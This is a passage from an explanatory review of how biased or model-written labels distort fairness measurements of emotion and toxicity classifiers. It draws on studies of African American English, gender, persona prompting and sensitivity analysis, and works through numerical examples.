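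The two sets of labels came from different annotators and also differed in the number of annotators per tweet. Of the AAE-dense tweets, 24% had one annotator and 76% had two, while the other tweets had 3.4 on average. Dorn and colleagues also describe two rules for combining ratings. Under the first, an emotion is present if any annotator rates it strong or two rate it slight. The second uses the most common rating and counts the emotion as present if annotators are sharply split.

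An invented example shows how much the number of annotators could matter. Suppose that in each dialect, 200 of every 1,000 tweets are plainly angry, 200 are borderline and 600 are calm. Each annotator has a 50% chance of seeing anger in a borderline tweet and always judges the other tweets correctly. The classifier flags 80% of borderline tweets and 20% of calm ones in both dialects. The table simplifies the two rules by reducing each annotator's judgment to whether they see anger.

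| | AAE-dense: one or two annotators | Other: three or four annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **One annotator who sees anger is enough** | | |
| Borderline tweets labelled not angry | 62 | 20 |
| FPR for anger | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| **Majority vote, with ties counted as angry** | | |
| Borderline tweets labelled not angry | 62 | 85 |
| FPR for anger | 25.6% | 27.4% |

The smaller number of annotators creates a false gap of almost 4 percentage points against AAE under the first rule, and of about 2 points in the other direction under the second. Dorn and colleagues measured a gap of 35 points for SpanEmo.

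SpanEmo flagged 91% of the tweets labelled angry. Suppose it flags 91% of angry tweets and 25% of calm ones in both dialects. For biased labels alone to explain the 60% FPR on AAE, about 53% of the AAE tweets labelled not angry would have to be angry by the standard used for the other tweets. This is unlikely, because the AAE speakers generally reported more anger than the outsiders. They also agreed with each other more about anger (a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among outsiders).

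The evidence on disgust is weaker. Most of the models also found too much disgust in AAE, but for this emotion the AAE speakers had marked less than the other annotators, so more of that gap may depend on whose labels are treated as correct. If speakers of a dialect understand it better, their labels are the better standard, but three people are a small sample. Four of the twelve annotators had also written the study, so they may have known what it was testing.

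The way the tweets were selected also makes the anger gap harder to interpret. The score that the researchers used to select AAE-dense tweets counted the "-ass" suffix and the n-word, so it favored tweets with strong language. A comparison with equally profane GAE tweets would show how much of the gap comes from swearing and how much from the rest of the dialect. Users whose friendly tweets are labeled angry are misread either way, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

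The researchers also counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo scored it at 0.05 or higher, which is a very low cut-off. At 0.5, both rates would probably be lower and the gap could be quite different. But the low cut-off can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o-mini gave labels rather than scores and still had a large gap.

### Anger on a map of Los Angeles

Dorn and colleagues also ran several of the models on the full set of tweets and averaged the predictions by neighbourhood. The models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents (a median correlation of 0.27) and less in those with a larger share of White residents (−0.51). For joy, the correlations were −0.10 with the share of Black residents and 0.27 with the share of White residents.

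This analysis doesn't use emotion labels, so the choice of annotators cannot have produced the result. But like demographic parity, it can't tell a biased classifier from a real difference in what people wrote. Two of the four models also recognised emotion very poorly in the labelled sample. The correlations are better evidence of a possible harm than of its cause. A researcher who used these models to map the mood of Los Angeles would report that Black neighbourhoods were angrier, and the error rates on the labelled tweets suggest that at least some of that difference would be false.

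### Emotions that men report and classifiers miss

Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used first-party labels on a much larger scale in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*. They analysed 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The posts came from 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female. The researchers grouped 16 mood tags into positive and negative.

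The researchers counted two kinds of error. A valence error is a positive label for a post that its author tagged with a negative mood, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral label for a post that its author tagged with a positive or negative mood. The researchers registered their plan for the main analysis in advance, which left less room to choose comparisons after seeing the results.

Valence errors were significantly more common for men in all 18 comparisons of overall sentiment, in 43 of 45 comparisons of broader emotions and in 115 of 144 comparisons of individual moods. They were not significantly more common for women in any comparison. In an exploratory test added later, nine language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts.

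Such a gap can distort research that compares emotion between groups or over time. Suppose men and women express an emotion equally often, and a classifier misses a share e of women's posts and e + Δ of men's. The emotion will then appear more common among women by

k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1.

If the classifier misses 30% of women's posts and 35% of men's, k is 0.70 / 0.65 − 1, or about 8%. Smirnov and colleagues found that k was above 10% for 48% of the combinations of model and mood and could reach 50%. For comparison, they cite a 40% rise in measured sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. However, k compares a group of only women with a group of only men. If one group were 60% women and the other 40%, the false difference in the example would be only about 1.5%.

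The averages also varied by mood. They were highest for "excited" (24%), "furious" (17%) and "lonely" (16%), and lowest for "annoyed", "frustrated" and "angry" (4% to 5%).

### Do human readers make the same mistake?

Smirnov and colleagues tested whether the problem might begin with human labels, using enISEAR, a set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events. Each writer had described an event that went with a given emotion, such as disgust at hunters killing a famous lion. The dataset's creators removed the emotion word and asked five readers to choose the right emotion from a list of seven. Readers were wrong in 27.8% of judgments of men's texts and 23.6% of judgments of women's.

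After a majority vote, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The lower p-value for individual judgments (p = 0.001) overstates the evidence because it assumes that five readings of the same text are independent.

A classifier that copied these majority answers exactly would pass a fairness test that used them as reference labels, even though it misread more of the men's texts than the women's.

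The reason for the gap is less clear. Readers may know less about how men express emotion, and classifiers trained on their labels may reproduce their mistakes. But men may also put less of their emotion into words. Smirnov and colleagues cite research that women are more emotionally expressive and that men have more difficulty describing their feelings. A TalkLife tag records how the author felt, so if a man tagged "Third weekend in a row with just me and the dog" as lonely and a classifier called it neutral, that would count as an error, although it is debatable whether he expressed any loneliness in the text.

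### The reader's background and the gender in the text

Readers' backgrounds can also affect which emotions they see. For *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) had more than 1,000 people rate how positive or negative speakers were in 500 video clips. Some people got the whole clip, and others got only the picture, sound or text. Ratings differed significantly by the raters' age, gender, ethnicity and education, including when raters had only the text.

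Ding and colleagues then tested existing sentiment models against the labels of different demographic groups. The choice of group changed a model's measured accuracy by up to 4.9 percentage points, more than the improvement most recent papers on such models had claimed. A typical change of annotators would matter less, since 4.9 points was the largest difference they found. They had no self-reports from the speakers, so they could show that groups of readers disagree but not which group reads speakers best.

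A classifier might also react to a person's gender when the text mentions it. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) swapped the gender in 1,000 captions describing people in photographs, for example by changing "man" to "woman". They then asked six language models what the person felt and compared how often each of 26 emotions came up for men and for women.

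The statistics give little support for gender bias, although Herbert and colleagues present the results as evidence of it. Only 4 of the 155 comparisons between men and women fell below the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and chance alone would produce about eight. None of the four involved GPT-5-mini, the newest GPT model in the test. The models could still be responding to gender, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. For example, if swapping the gender added anger to 30 captions and removed it from 30 others, the totals would stay the same. Herbert and colleagues could have checked for this by comparing the two versions of each caption. They also cite a 2024 study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, which did find gender stereotypes when language models named the emotion that a situation would cause in a man or a woman.

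Swapping words such as "he" and "she" can't test for the gap that Smirnov and colleagues found, because it leaves the rest of a person's writing unchanged. Their classifiers did not receive the author's gender, so any difference had to come from what men and women wrote.

### Whether self-reports deserve to be the standard

Authors know things about their feelings that no reader can, but their labels can be wrong. Li and colleagues could find no reasonable justification in the post for 9.2% of the authors' labels in their study. They kept these labels because an outsider can't prove that an author is mistaken. Some posts were up to a year old, so authors may have misremembered what they meant.

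Random mistakes of this kind would make every classifier look worse but wouldn't necessarily create a gap between groups. A gap can arise if one group reports its feelings less accurately. Suppose a classifier correctly recognises whether the author felt good or bad in 90% of women's posts and 90% of men's, and 5% of women's mood tags and 10% of men's have the wrong sign. If the classifier's mistakes are independent of the tagging mistakes, it will disagree with 14% of women's tags and 18% of men's, although it is equally accurate for both.

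Such differences are plausible on TalkLife, where a mood tag is also a message to other users, and a man who feels low may not want to say so. But only some misreporting would affect the result. If a sad man tags his post "angry", the analysis is unaffected because both moods count as negative. The enISEAR data also make it less likely that misreporting explains everything, because the writers were given an emotion to start from and did not have to identify or admit what they were feeling at that moment. Men might still have chosen less typical events or described them more briefly.

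The right standard depends on what a classifier is for. A company that wants to know whether its replies sound irritated should ask the people who read them. A researcher who studies how a community expresses anger needs readers who know its language, as Dorn and colleagues had for AAE. For a support service that wants to find people in distress, self-reports are imperfect but the closest available standard. Whether the service should use a classifier for this at all is a separate question.

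A test with both first-party and third-party labels can also help explain a gap. If male readers recognised the loneliness in men's posts and female readers did not, the text would convey the emotion, and better labels could teach a classifier to detect it. If neither group recognised it, the posts would probably contain too little information, and relabelling them would not help. A classifier should then be able to answer "can't tell", because "neutral" would wrongly suggest that the man with the dog was fine.

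## What changes when language models write the labels

A team can use a language model to label text instead of hiring people. Language models have matched the emotion labels writers gave their own texts somewhat better than strangers did, and researchers increasingly use them to label hate and abuse as well.

### How a language model labels a text

The team writes a prompt that contains instructions, a set of allowed labels and the text to label. One prompt in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) defines hate speech as language that attacks or demeans people because of traits such as race or religion. The model must then predict how people would label the text, answering only 0 or 1. A second version adds an annotator's background, and the model must predict how that annotator would label the text. This is called persona prompting. Some prompts tell the model that it *is* the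 annotator.

Language models can label text cheaply. *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-3 could cut labelling costs by up to 96%. A model also tends to give the same answer when the same prompt is repeated, and using one spares human annotators from spending days reading abuse.

A model that labels text consistently makes fewer random errors, but its labels can still be biased. If it misreads a dialect, it can make the same mistake in thousands of posts, and a vote among five runs of the model will mostly repeat it. Using several different models may not help much either. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. Eighteen rated texts in African American English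 (AAE) as more toxic than texts in standard American English. All 19 rated the AAE texts as more likely to express anger, although the difference was statistically significant for only nine.

The models may share this bias because their training data has the same gaps. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research that found that automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE, and that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

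### Seventeen models on Bangla comments

In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested how a model's labels change with the identity in the prompt and with the prompt's wording. They collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students labelled each comment as "not hateful" or as one of five harmful categories, such as violence or propaganda, and the majority answer became the reference label. The 17 models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the newest date from around the start of 2025.

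Each prompt told the model it was a Bangla hate speech annotator with a given identity. The prompts used eleven identities, such as "female", "Hindu" and "journalist", and ten negations, such as "not female". The researchers counted how often a model changed its label for a comment when they swapped an identity for its negation. The table shows some of the results and each model's agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level).

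| Model | Labels changed: female / not female | Labels changed: journalist / not journalist | Kappa as "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.75 |
| o1 | 6.6% | 5.0% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.4% | 6.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.7% | 31.5% | 0.24 |

Llama 3.2 (3B) was the most consistent of the 17 models on gender, but it agreed with the human labels barely more often than chance. A model would be perfectly consistent if it ignored both the identity and the comment.

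Hasan and colleagues treat a changed label as evidence of bias, which makes sense if a team wants one standard for everyone. But women and men, or journalists and others, may disagree about some comments, and labels from three students can't show whether a change brought the model closer to the views of the group in the prompt. Some changes may also be random. The same doubts apply to an earlier experiment on English texts, in which Das and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 changed between 1.7% and 12.4% of their labels after similar swaps.

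The wording of the instructions also affected the results. For comments about gender, Hasan and colleagues tried a one-line request, a paragraph, a bulleted list and a version with worked examples. DeepSeek R1 Distill (70B) changed fewer than 3% of its labels between "female" and "not female" under every version. The researchers report rates above 26% for three other models, including Mixtral. Mixtral's rate in the main test was only 0.8%, so a team that tried a single wording could have concluded that the model ignored gender.

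Asking a model to explain its labels is a poor way to check them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reasons resembled the human annotators' reasons as closely as o1's did, although o1's labels matched the annotators' labels far more often.

### Whether a persona reproduces a group's judgments

Persona prompting would be useful for fairness tests if a model told to answer as a Muslim woman labelled texts the way Muslim women do. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested persona prompting with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on 1,200 machine-written statements about six groups. For all six groups, Gemini detected hate better with a one-line persona from the target group than with one from outside it. But it did better still with no persona. On statements about women, its F1 score was 0.68 with a female persona, 0.62 with a male persona and 0.76 with none.

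Gajewska and colleagues also built detailed characters from Wikipedia articles. The in-group characters scored higher than the plain prompt for four of the six groups, but on statements about Black people a White character scored higher than a Black one (0.86 against 0.81). These scores don't measure whether the personas answered like the real groups, because the reference labels came from general crowd workers. A Muslim persona that reproduced Muslims' judgments perfectly could still score badly if those judgments differed from the crowd workers' labels.

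Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, using four models from 2024 on English and Spanish tweets that may be sexist. Adding an annotator's gender, age, ethnicity, education and region changed the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by no more than two percentage points. It lowered the F1 of Llama 3.3 (70B) on Spanish tweets from 0.62 to 0.51. This study also scored the models against one label per tweet, so it shows that personas did little for accuracy but not whether they brought the models' labels closer to those of any group.

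Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, made the more direct comparison, between a model's answers and the ratings of the group in the prompt. They tested 23 models from 2024 and 2025, all free to download, on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. The offensiveness ratings were those that Pei and Jurgens had collected. For each text, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each point on a five-point scale and compared this distribution with the group's ratings:

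s = 1 − EMD / 4.

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If all of a group's ratings of a comment are 2 and all of the model's are 4, the EMD is 2 and s is 0.5. A perfect match has an s of 1.

Without a persona, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated annotators. For models trained to follow instructions, adding a Black persona worsened the match with Black annotators' offensiveness ratings. It lowered s by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one step further away. The drop was 0.087 for Black women and 0.035 for women in general. The next table may show why. It compares each group's real difference from the overall average offensiveness rating with the change that the persona caused, on a scale from 0 to 1.

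| Group in the persona | Group's real difference from average | Change caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost the same as everyone else, but the models gave higher ratings when told to answer as a woman. They seem to have relied on a stereotype that women take offence more easily. When told to answer as a Black annotator, the models changed their ratings in the right direction but by too much, which generally moved ratings that were already too high further from the human ones. Models without instruction training usually improved when given a persona, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction training causes the problem. The personas did not harm minority groups in this way when the models rated politeness.

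The figures for Black annotators are less certain than those for women. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's view of one text may come from one or two people. Maurer and colleagues also found that a few strict or lenient annotators could explain the racial gap in Pei and Jurgens's data.

Another test of 2025 models suggests that personas do not remove a general tendency to over-flag. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral Medium and Qwen3-32B label posts from HateXplain. All three labelled posts too severely on average, with or without a persona. Under almost every persona, GPT-OSS-120B labelled more than half of the merely offensive posts as hate speech.

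### Asking for a percentage instead

Models can do better when asked to estimate a group's opinion than when asked to act as one of its members. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

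A language model can estimate the percentage of women who find a comment toxic more accurately than a small sample of women can, and still bias a fairness test. A few yes-or-no answers give only a rough estimate of a percentage. Suppose 40% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the average of five has 0.048. A model that always guesses 20 percentage points too high has a squared error of only 0.04, but its estimate of 60% would give the comment the wrong majority label. Over thousands of comments, the women's random errors would also largely cancel out in the average, while the model's 20-point error would remain.

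Amin and colleagues warn that a model can settle on a wrong answer in this way. In a second dataset, on chatbot safety, GPT-OSS-120B's errors grew as groups became more narrowly defined and were generally larger for smaller racial groups. A team is most likely to lack human annotators for these groups. People also beat most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

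### When agreement looks like accuracy

Model-written labels can also hide a classifier's errors when the classifier resembles the model that wrote them. The two may have learned from the same web pages or human labels, or the team may have trained the classifier on the labelling model's answers. If both misread AAE in the same way, the test counts their shared mistakes as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Using a more accurate labelling model therefore may not reduce the overlap.

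In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how model-written labels affect a classifier's score, using 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Llama 3.1 (70B) had an F1 of 0.44 against labels from crowd workers, but 0.62 against labels from GPT-4. Human review did not solve the problem, since GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who labelled unaided and 0.79 against workers who saw its suggestions first. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster.

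Unlike Schroeder and colleagues, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) compared demographic groups. In *False Confidence*, they trained a model to outline bones and discs in MRI scans of the neck, using a mixture of expert and machine-made outlines. They then scored its predictions on 76 scans twice, first against experts' outlines and then against those of a second model trained only on expert outlines. They used the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap and has the same formula as F1.

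| | Expert labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Gap between best and worst age group | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Significant differences by sex, race or age | 0 of 63 tests | 11 of 63 tests |

The predictions were identical, so only the labels can explain the change. The two models had learned partly from the same expert outlines and agreed with each other more than either agreed with the experts. Juni and colleagues argue that this agreement removed so much random variation that a negligible age gap became statistically significant.

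The jump from 0 to 11 is smaller than it looks because all 11 results concern age and repeat one comparison with different age bands and versions of the score. The reported test statistics imply a p-value for age of about 0.03 with expert labels and 0.003 with machine labels, before correcting for multiple tests. The gap and the standard deviation shrank by about the same factor, so those two figures can't explain the change by themselves. The test compares ranks, and a few very poor scores can inflate a standard deviation without affecting ranks much.

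The experiment with GPT-4 and Llama shows that the inflated score also occurs with text. The false significance could occur too, because error rates near zero vary less by chance. With 2,000 harmless posts per group, a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 2% is statistically significant, but one between 10% and 11% is not. A team that reports only significance could therefore mistake a tiny gap for a serious one.

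The effect is probably a different size for language models, since the two imaging models were near copies and a general language model may differ more from the classifier it is used to test. Juni and colleagues can recommend expert labels as the standard because experts can come close to the true edge of a bone. That remedy only partly applies to offensive language, where the human labels may themselves be biased. A labelling model that is harsher on one dialect could hide a real gap between groups or exaggerate it, depending on whether the classifier shares the bias. Juni and colleagues cite an earlier breast MRI study in which biased machine labels made the gap look larger.

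A team can still use cheap model labels if people label a random sample of the same texts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes two families of methods that combine the two kinds of label, including one called prediction-powered inference. In the simplest case, a model labels 10,000 posts from one group and people also label 500 of them. If the model labels 12% of those 500 hateful and people label 8% hateful, the team subtracts 4 percentage points from the model's estimate for all 10,000. A fairness test needs a separate human sample for each group, because the model's error may differ between them. The correction only aligns the estimate with the human labels, so any bias in those labels remains.

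## How biased labels distort the measured gap between groups

Biased labels can hide a gap between two groups' error rates, leave it unchanged or create one that doesn't exist. The result depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the classifier makes the same mistakes as the annotators. An invented example with known true labels shows the difference.

### The same wrong labels, two different results

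Groups A and B each have 1,000 texts, of which 200 are truly toxic. The classifier flags 160 of the toxic texts in each group, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 80% for both. It also flags 240 of group A's 800 harmless texts but only 80 of group B's. Its false positive rate (FPR) against the correct labels is therefore 30% for A and 10% for B.

Suppose the annotators mislabel 160 of group A's harmless texts as toxic, perhaps because they misread the dialect, and label everything else correctly. Group A now has 360 texts labelled toxic and 640 labelled harmless. The classifier's predictions haven't changed, but its measured error rates now depend on how many of the 160 mislabelled texts it flagged.

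If the classifier reacts to the same words as the annotators, it might flag 150 of the 160 mislabelled texts. Those 150 false alarms then count as correct decisions, which leaves 90 false positives among 640 texts. If the label errors are independent of the predictions, the classifier flags 30% of the mislabelled texts, or 48, the same rate as for A's other harmless texts.

| Group A | True labels | Shared errors | Independent errors |
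|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled texts that the classifier flags | none mislabelled | 150 of 160 | 48 of 160 |
| FPR | 240/800 = 30% | 90/640 = 14.1% | 192/640 = 30% |
| TPR | 160/200 = 80% | 310/360 = 86.1% | 208/360 = 57.8% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 86% | 65.6% |
| FPR gap to group B | 20 points | 4.1 points | 20 points |
| TPR gap to group B | 0 points | 6.1 points | −22.2 points |

Errors that the annotators and the classifier share hide most of the gap. A tester would see a 4-point difference in the false positive rate and might call it minor. If the annotators had mislabelled 178 of A's harmless texts and the classifier had flagged all of them, the measured gap would have disappeared.

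Independent label errors leave the gap in false positive rates intact but create a false gap in true positive rates. The classifier then seems to miss far more toxic texts from group A, and a developer might respond by lowering the cut-off for that group. This would produce more false alarms for group A, which the classifier already treats worst.

### Why classifiers tend to repeat annotators' mistakes

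A classifier is likely to share the test labels' errors if it learned from the same annotators, or from others with the same blind spots. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels in the training data. Even a weak bias, with a flipping rate of 0.2, had a sizable effect on fairness, and label bias did more damage than having too few examples of the group.

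As a model learns biased labels, the measured gap between groups can shrink while the true gap grows. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline faces in photographs. They shrank the reference outlines for a growing share of the women and left the men's unchanged. With half of the women's outlines altered, the accuracy gap between men and women was 11.4 points measured against the altered labels and 5.5 points against the true ones. With three quarters altered, the measured gap fell to 10.0 points while the true gap rose to 17.0.

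At the halfway stage, the model was probably still drawing mostly correct outlines for women, which didn't match the altered labels, so it looked worse than it was. Later it learned to draw the shrunken outlines and scored better against the labels as a result. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". A developer who watched only the measured gap would have thought the model was getting fairer. The exact figures don't carry over to text, where a label is right or wrong rather than partly right, but the mechanism is the same as in the worked example.

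### Sensitivity analysis for missed positives

In practice, nobody knows which labels are wrong, but researchers can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how far the true error rate could be from the measured one if a given share of labels were wrong. Fogliato and colleagues developed one for criminal justice, where courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Researchers usually test these scores against arrest records, which leave out people who reoffended without being arrested.

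These "hidden recidivists" could create label bias if police catch one group more often than another. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. They assume that there are no false arrests, so every label error is a missed positive. To keep the mathematics simple, they also treat the records of Black defendants as complete and vary only the share of White defendants who are hidden recidivists.

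Write p_ij for the share of a group's members with label i and prediction j, where 1 means rearrested or flagged and 0 means not. For example, p01 is the share whom the score flagged as high-risk but the police didn't arrest again. Let α be the share who are hidden recidivists and α1 the part of α that the score flagged. These people are not really false positives or true negatives, so the analysis takes them out:

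true FPR = (p01 − α1) / (p00 + p01 − α).

The analyst can calculate every p from the data, but not α or α1. The analyst therefore picks a value for α and calculates the FPR twice, first assuming the score flagged as many of the hidden recidivists as possible, then assuming it flagged as few as possible. For that α, the true FPR must lie between the two results. The analyst then repeats this with larger values of α to see at what value the conclusion would change.

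Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a risk score that the news organisation ProPublica criticised in 2016 for its higher FPR and lower false negative rate (FNR) among Black defendants. When they set α to 0.12, which makes the White reoffending rate equal to the Black one, these gaps usually grew. Equal reoffending rates would therefore not necessarily make the score fair, although its defenders have argued that such gaps simply follow from different rearrest rates.

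They also looked at calibration, which requires that a given score mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups. COMPAS passed this test on the arrest records. It would have failed if only 20 White defendants, all at the same score level, had reoffended without being arrested.

The method often leaves a wide range of possible values. With α at 0.12, the AUC for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the extremes are unlikely, because hidden recidivists probably have a wide range of scores.

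### The same calculation for false toxic labels

Annotators can miss hate speech, but the main worry for speakers of African American English (AAE) is the reverse, that annotators label harmless texts as toxic. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) made the same reversal for COMPAS by assuming false convictions instead of missed offences. They consider this assumption less realistic for crime but say it may suit other settings.

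Let β be the share of a group's texts that annotators wrongly labelled toxic, and β1 the part of β that the classifier also flagged. These texts belong with the harmless ones, so the calculation now adds them back:

true FPR = (p01 + β1) / (p00 + p01 + β).

The mislabelled texts that the classifier flagged can't outnumber all the flagged texts labelled toxic (p11), and the mislabelled texts it didn't flag can't outnumber all the unflagged texts labelled toxic (p10). So β1 lies between max(0, β − p10) and min(β, p11).

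In the worked example with shared errors, group A has p00 = 0.55, p01 = 0.09, p10 = 0.05 and p11 = 0.31. A tester who knew only these shares and that β was 0.16 could work out that at least 0.11 of β was flagged, because at most 0.05 of it can fall in p10. The true FPR is therefore at least (0.09 + 0.11) / 0.80 = 25% and at most (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.80 = 31.25%. This range includes the true 30%, while the measured 14.1% is far below it.

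| Share of A's texts wrongly labelled toxic (β) | Possible true FPR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1% |
| 0.02 | 13.6% to 16.7% |
| 0.05 | 13.0% to 20.3% |
| 0.10 | 18.9% to 25.7% |
| 0.16 | 25.0% to 31.3% |
| 0.20 | 28.6% to 34.5% |

If group B's labels are right, A's true FPR is above B's 10% in every row, so the tester can be sure there is a gap without knowing its size. This conclusion is less certain if B's labels may be wrong. If annotators wrongly labelled 4% of B's texts toxic and the classifier flagged all of those, B's true FPR would be 14.3%, and there would be no gap if A's labels had no errors.

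The formula also shows the direction of the distortion, because the true FPR is a weighted average of the measured FPR and the share of mislabelled texts that the classifier flags. The measured FPR is therefore too low whenever the classifier flags mislabelled texts more often than texts labelled harmless. In the example, it flags 94% of the mislabelled texts and 14% of the texts labelled harmless. Fogliato and colleagues prove the corresponding rule for missed positives.

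Labels can be wrong in both directions at once, and a test set may also leave out part of the population. Fawkes and colleagues built software that searches for the largest and smallest fairness gaps consistent with any combination of these problems. They used it on 14 standard datasets, in areas such as lending and university admissions, and found that even small amounts of bias could make a fairness result meaningless. On one census dataset, a classifier trained to satisfy equalised odds could have had the largest possible gap if 5% of the labels were wrong and the data left out 5% of the population.

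That worst case assumes every error falls where it distorts the measured gap most. A tester can narrow the range by adding assumptions, for example that annotators never miss real hate. But Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption creates a false sense of security, and they recommend starting the analysis with as few assumptions as possible.

### When equal error rates on biased labels mean equal error rates in truth

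A classifier that passes a fairness test on imperfect labels might also pass on the true ones. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, worked out one set of conditions. If annotators mislabel the same share of harmless texts in every group, and the same share of toxic texts, then a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on their labels also satisfies it on the true labels. If annotators mislabel harmless texts at different rates, the hidden gap in the FPR is

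|measured TPR − measured FPR| × |ε_A − ε_B|,

where ε_A and ε_B are the shares of each group's harmless texts that annotators label toxic. Suppose a classifier has a measured TPR of 80% and a measured FPR of 10% in both groups, and the annotators mislabel 3% of one group's harmless texts and 12% of the other's. The true FPRs then differ by 0.70 × 0.09, or 6.3 percentage points. With a measured TPR of 95% and FPR of 2%, the hidden gap would be 8.4 points. A classifier that matches the biased labels more closely also reproduces more of their bias.

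The result depends on the assumption that the classifier flags harmless texts mislabelled as toxic exactly as often as truly toxic texts with the same label. Wang and colleagues justify this strong version of shared errors by pointing out that the classifier learned only from the annotators' labels. In the worked example, the classifier flags 94% of the mislabelled texts and 80% of the toxic ones, so the assumption is roughly but not exactly right.

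Even when label errors are independent of the classifier's predictions, mislabelling both groups at the same rate can create a false gap between them. Suppose a classifier has a true TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 10% for two groups, and annotators mislabel 10% of each group's harmless texts as toxic. One group has 200 toxic texts in 1,000 and the other has 100. The measured TPR is 168/280, or 60%, for the first group and 89/190, or 47%, for the second. This 13-point gap appears because false labels make up a larger share of the texts labelled toxic in the group with less real toxicity.

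Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, found that purely random label errors had a similar effect. They flipped up to 30% of the test labels in several datasets, including one of 1.8 million online comments, while leaving the models unchanged. In every dataset, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. They attributed this to group size. But flipping the same share of labels should not, on average, shift a small group's result further than a large group's, although the shift would be less predictable, so other differences between the groups probably contributed.

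In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) studied which fairness criteria still hold under which label errors. They considered decisions such as loans, where developers had forced classifiers to satisfy a criterion on biased training labels, and checked whether the classifiers still satisfied it on the true labels. The results below are translated to moderation.

| Error in one group's labels | Equal flagging rates (demographic parity) | Equal TPR | Equal FPR |
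|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts labelled harmless | survives | survives | generally fails |
| Harmless texts labelled toxic | survives | generally fails | survives |

Biased labels don't change demographic parity, because it is measured without them. When harmless texts are labeled toxic at random, the FPR stays the same because the texts still labeled harmless remain representative. These errors distort the TPR because it counts the mislabeled texts as toxic. These results match the column for independent errors in the worked example.

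Liao and Naghizadeh assume that labelling errors are random within each group, meaning that every text with the same true label has the same chance of being mislabelled. But annotators who misread a dialect make most of their mistakes on texts with certain words or grammar, and a classifier may react to the same features. The classifier can then have equal FPRs across groups on the biased labels but unequal FPRs on the true labels.

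A classifier can also keep satisfying a fairness criterion while getting worse for everyone. When some qualified applicants from one group were wrongly labelled unqualified, the best cut-offs under demographic parity or equal TPR became stricter for both groups, so the groups remained equal on the chosen criterion but fewer qualified people from each were accepted. In moderation, the equivalent would be a classifier that misses more hate against both groups.

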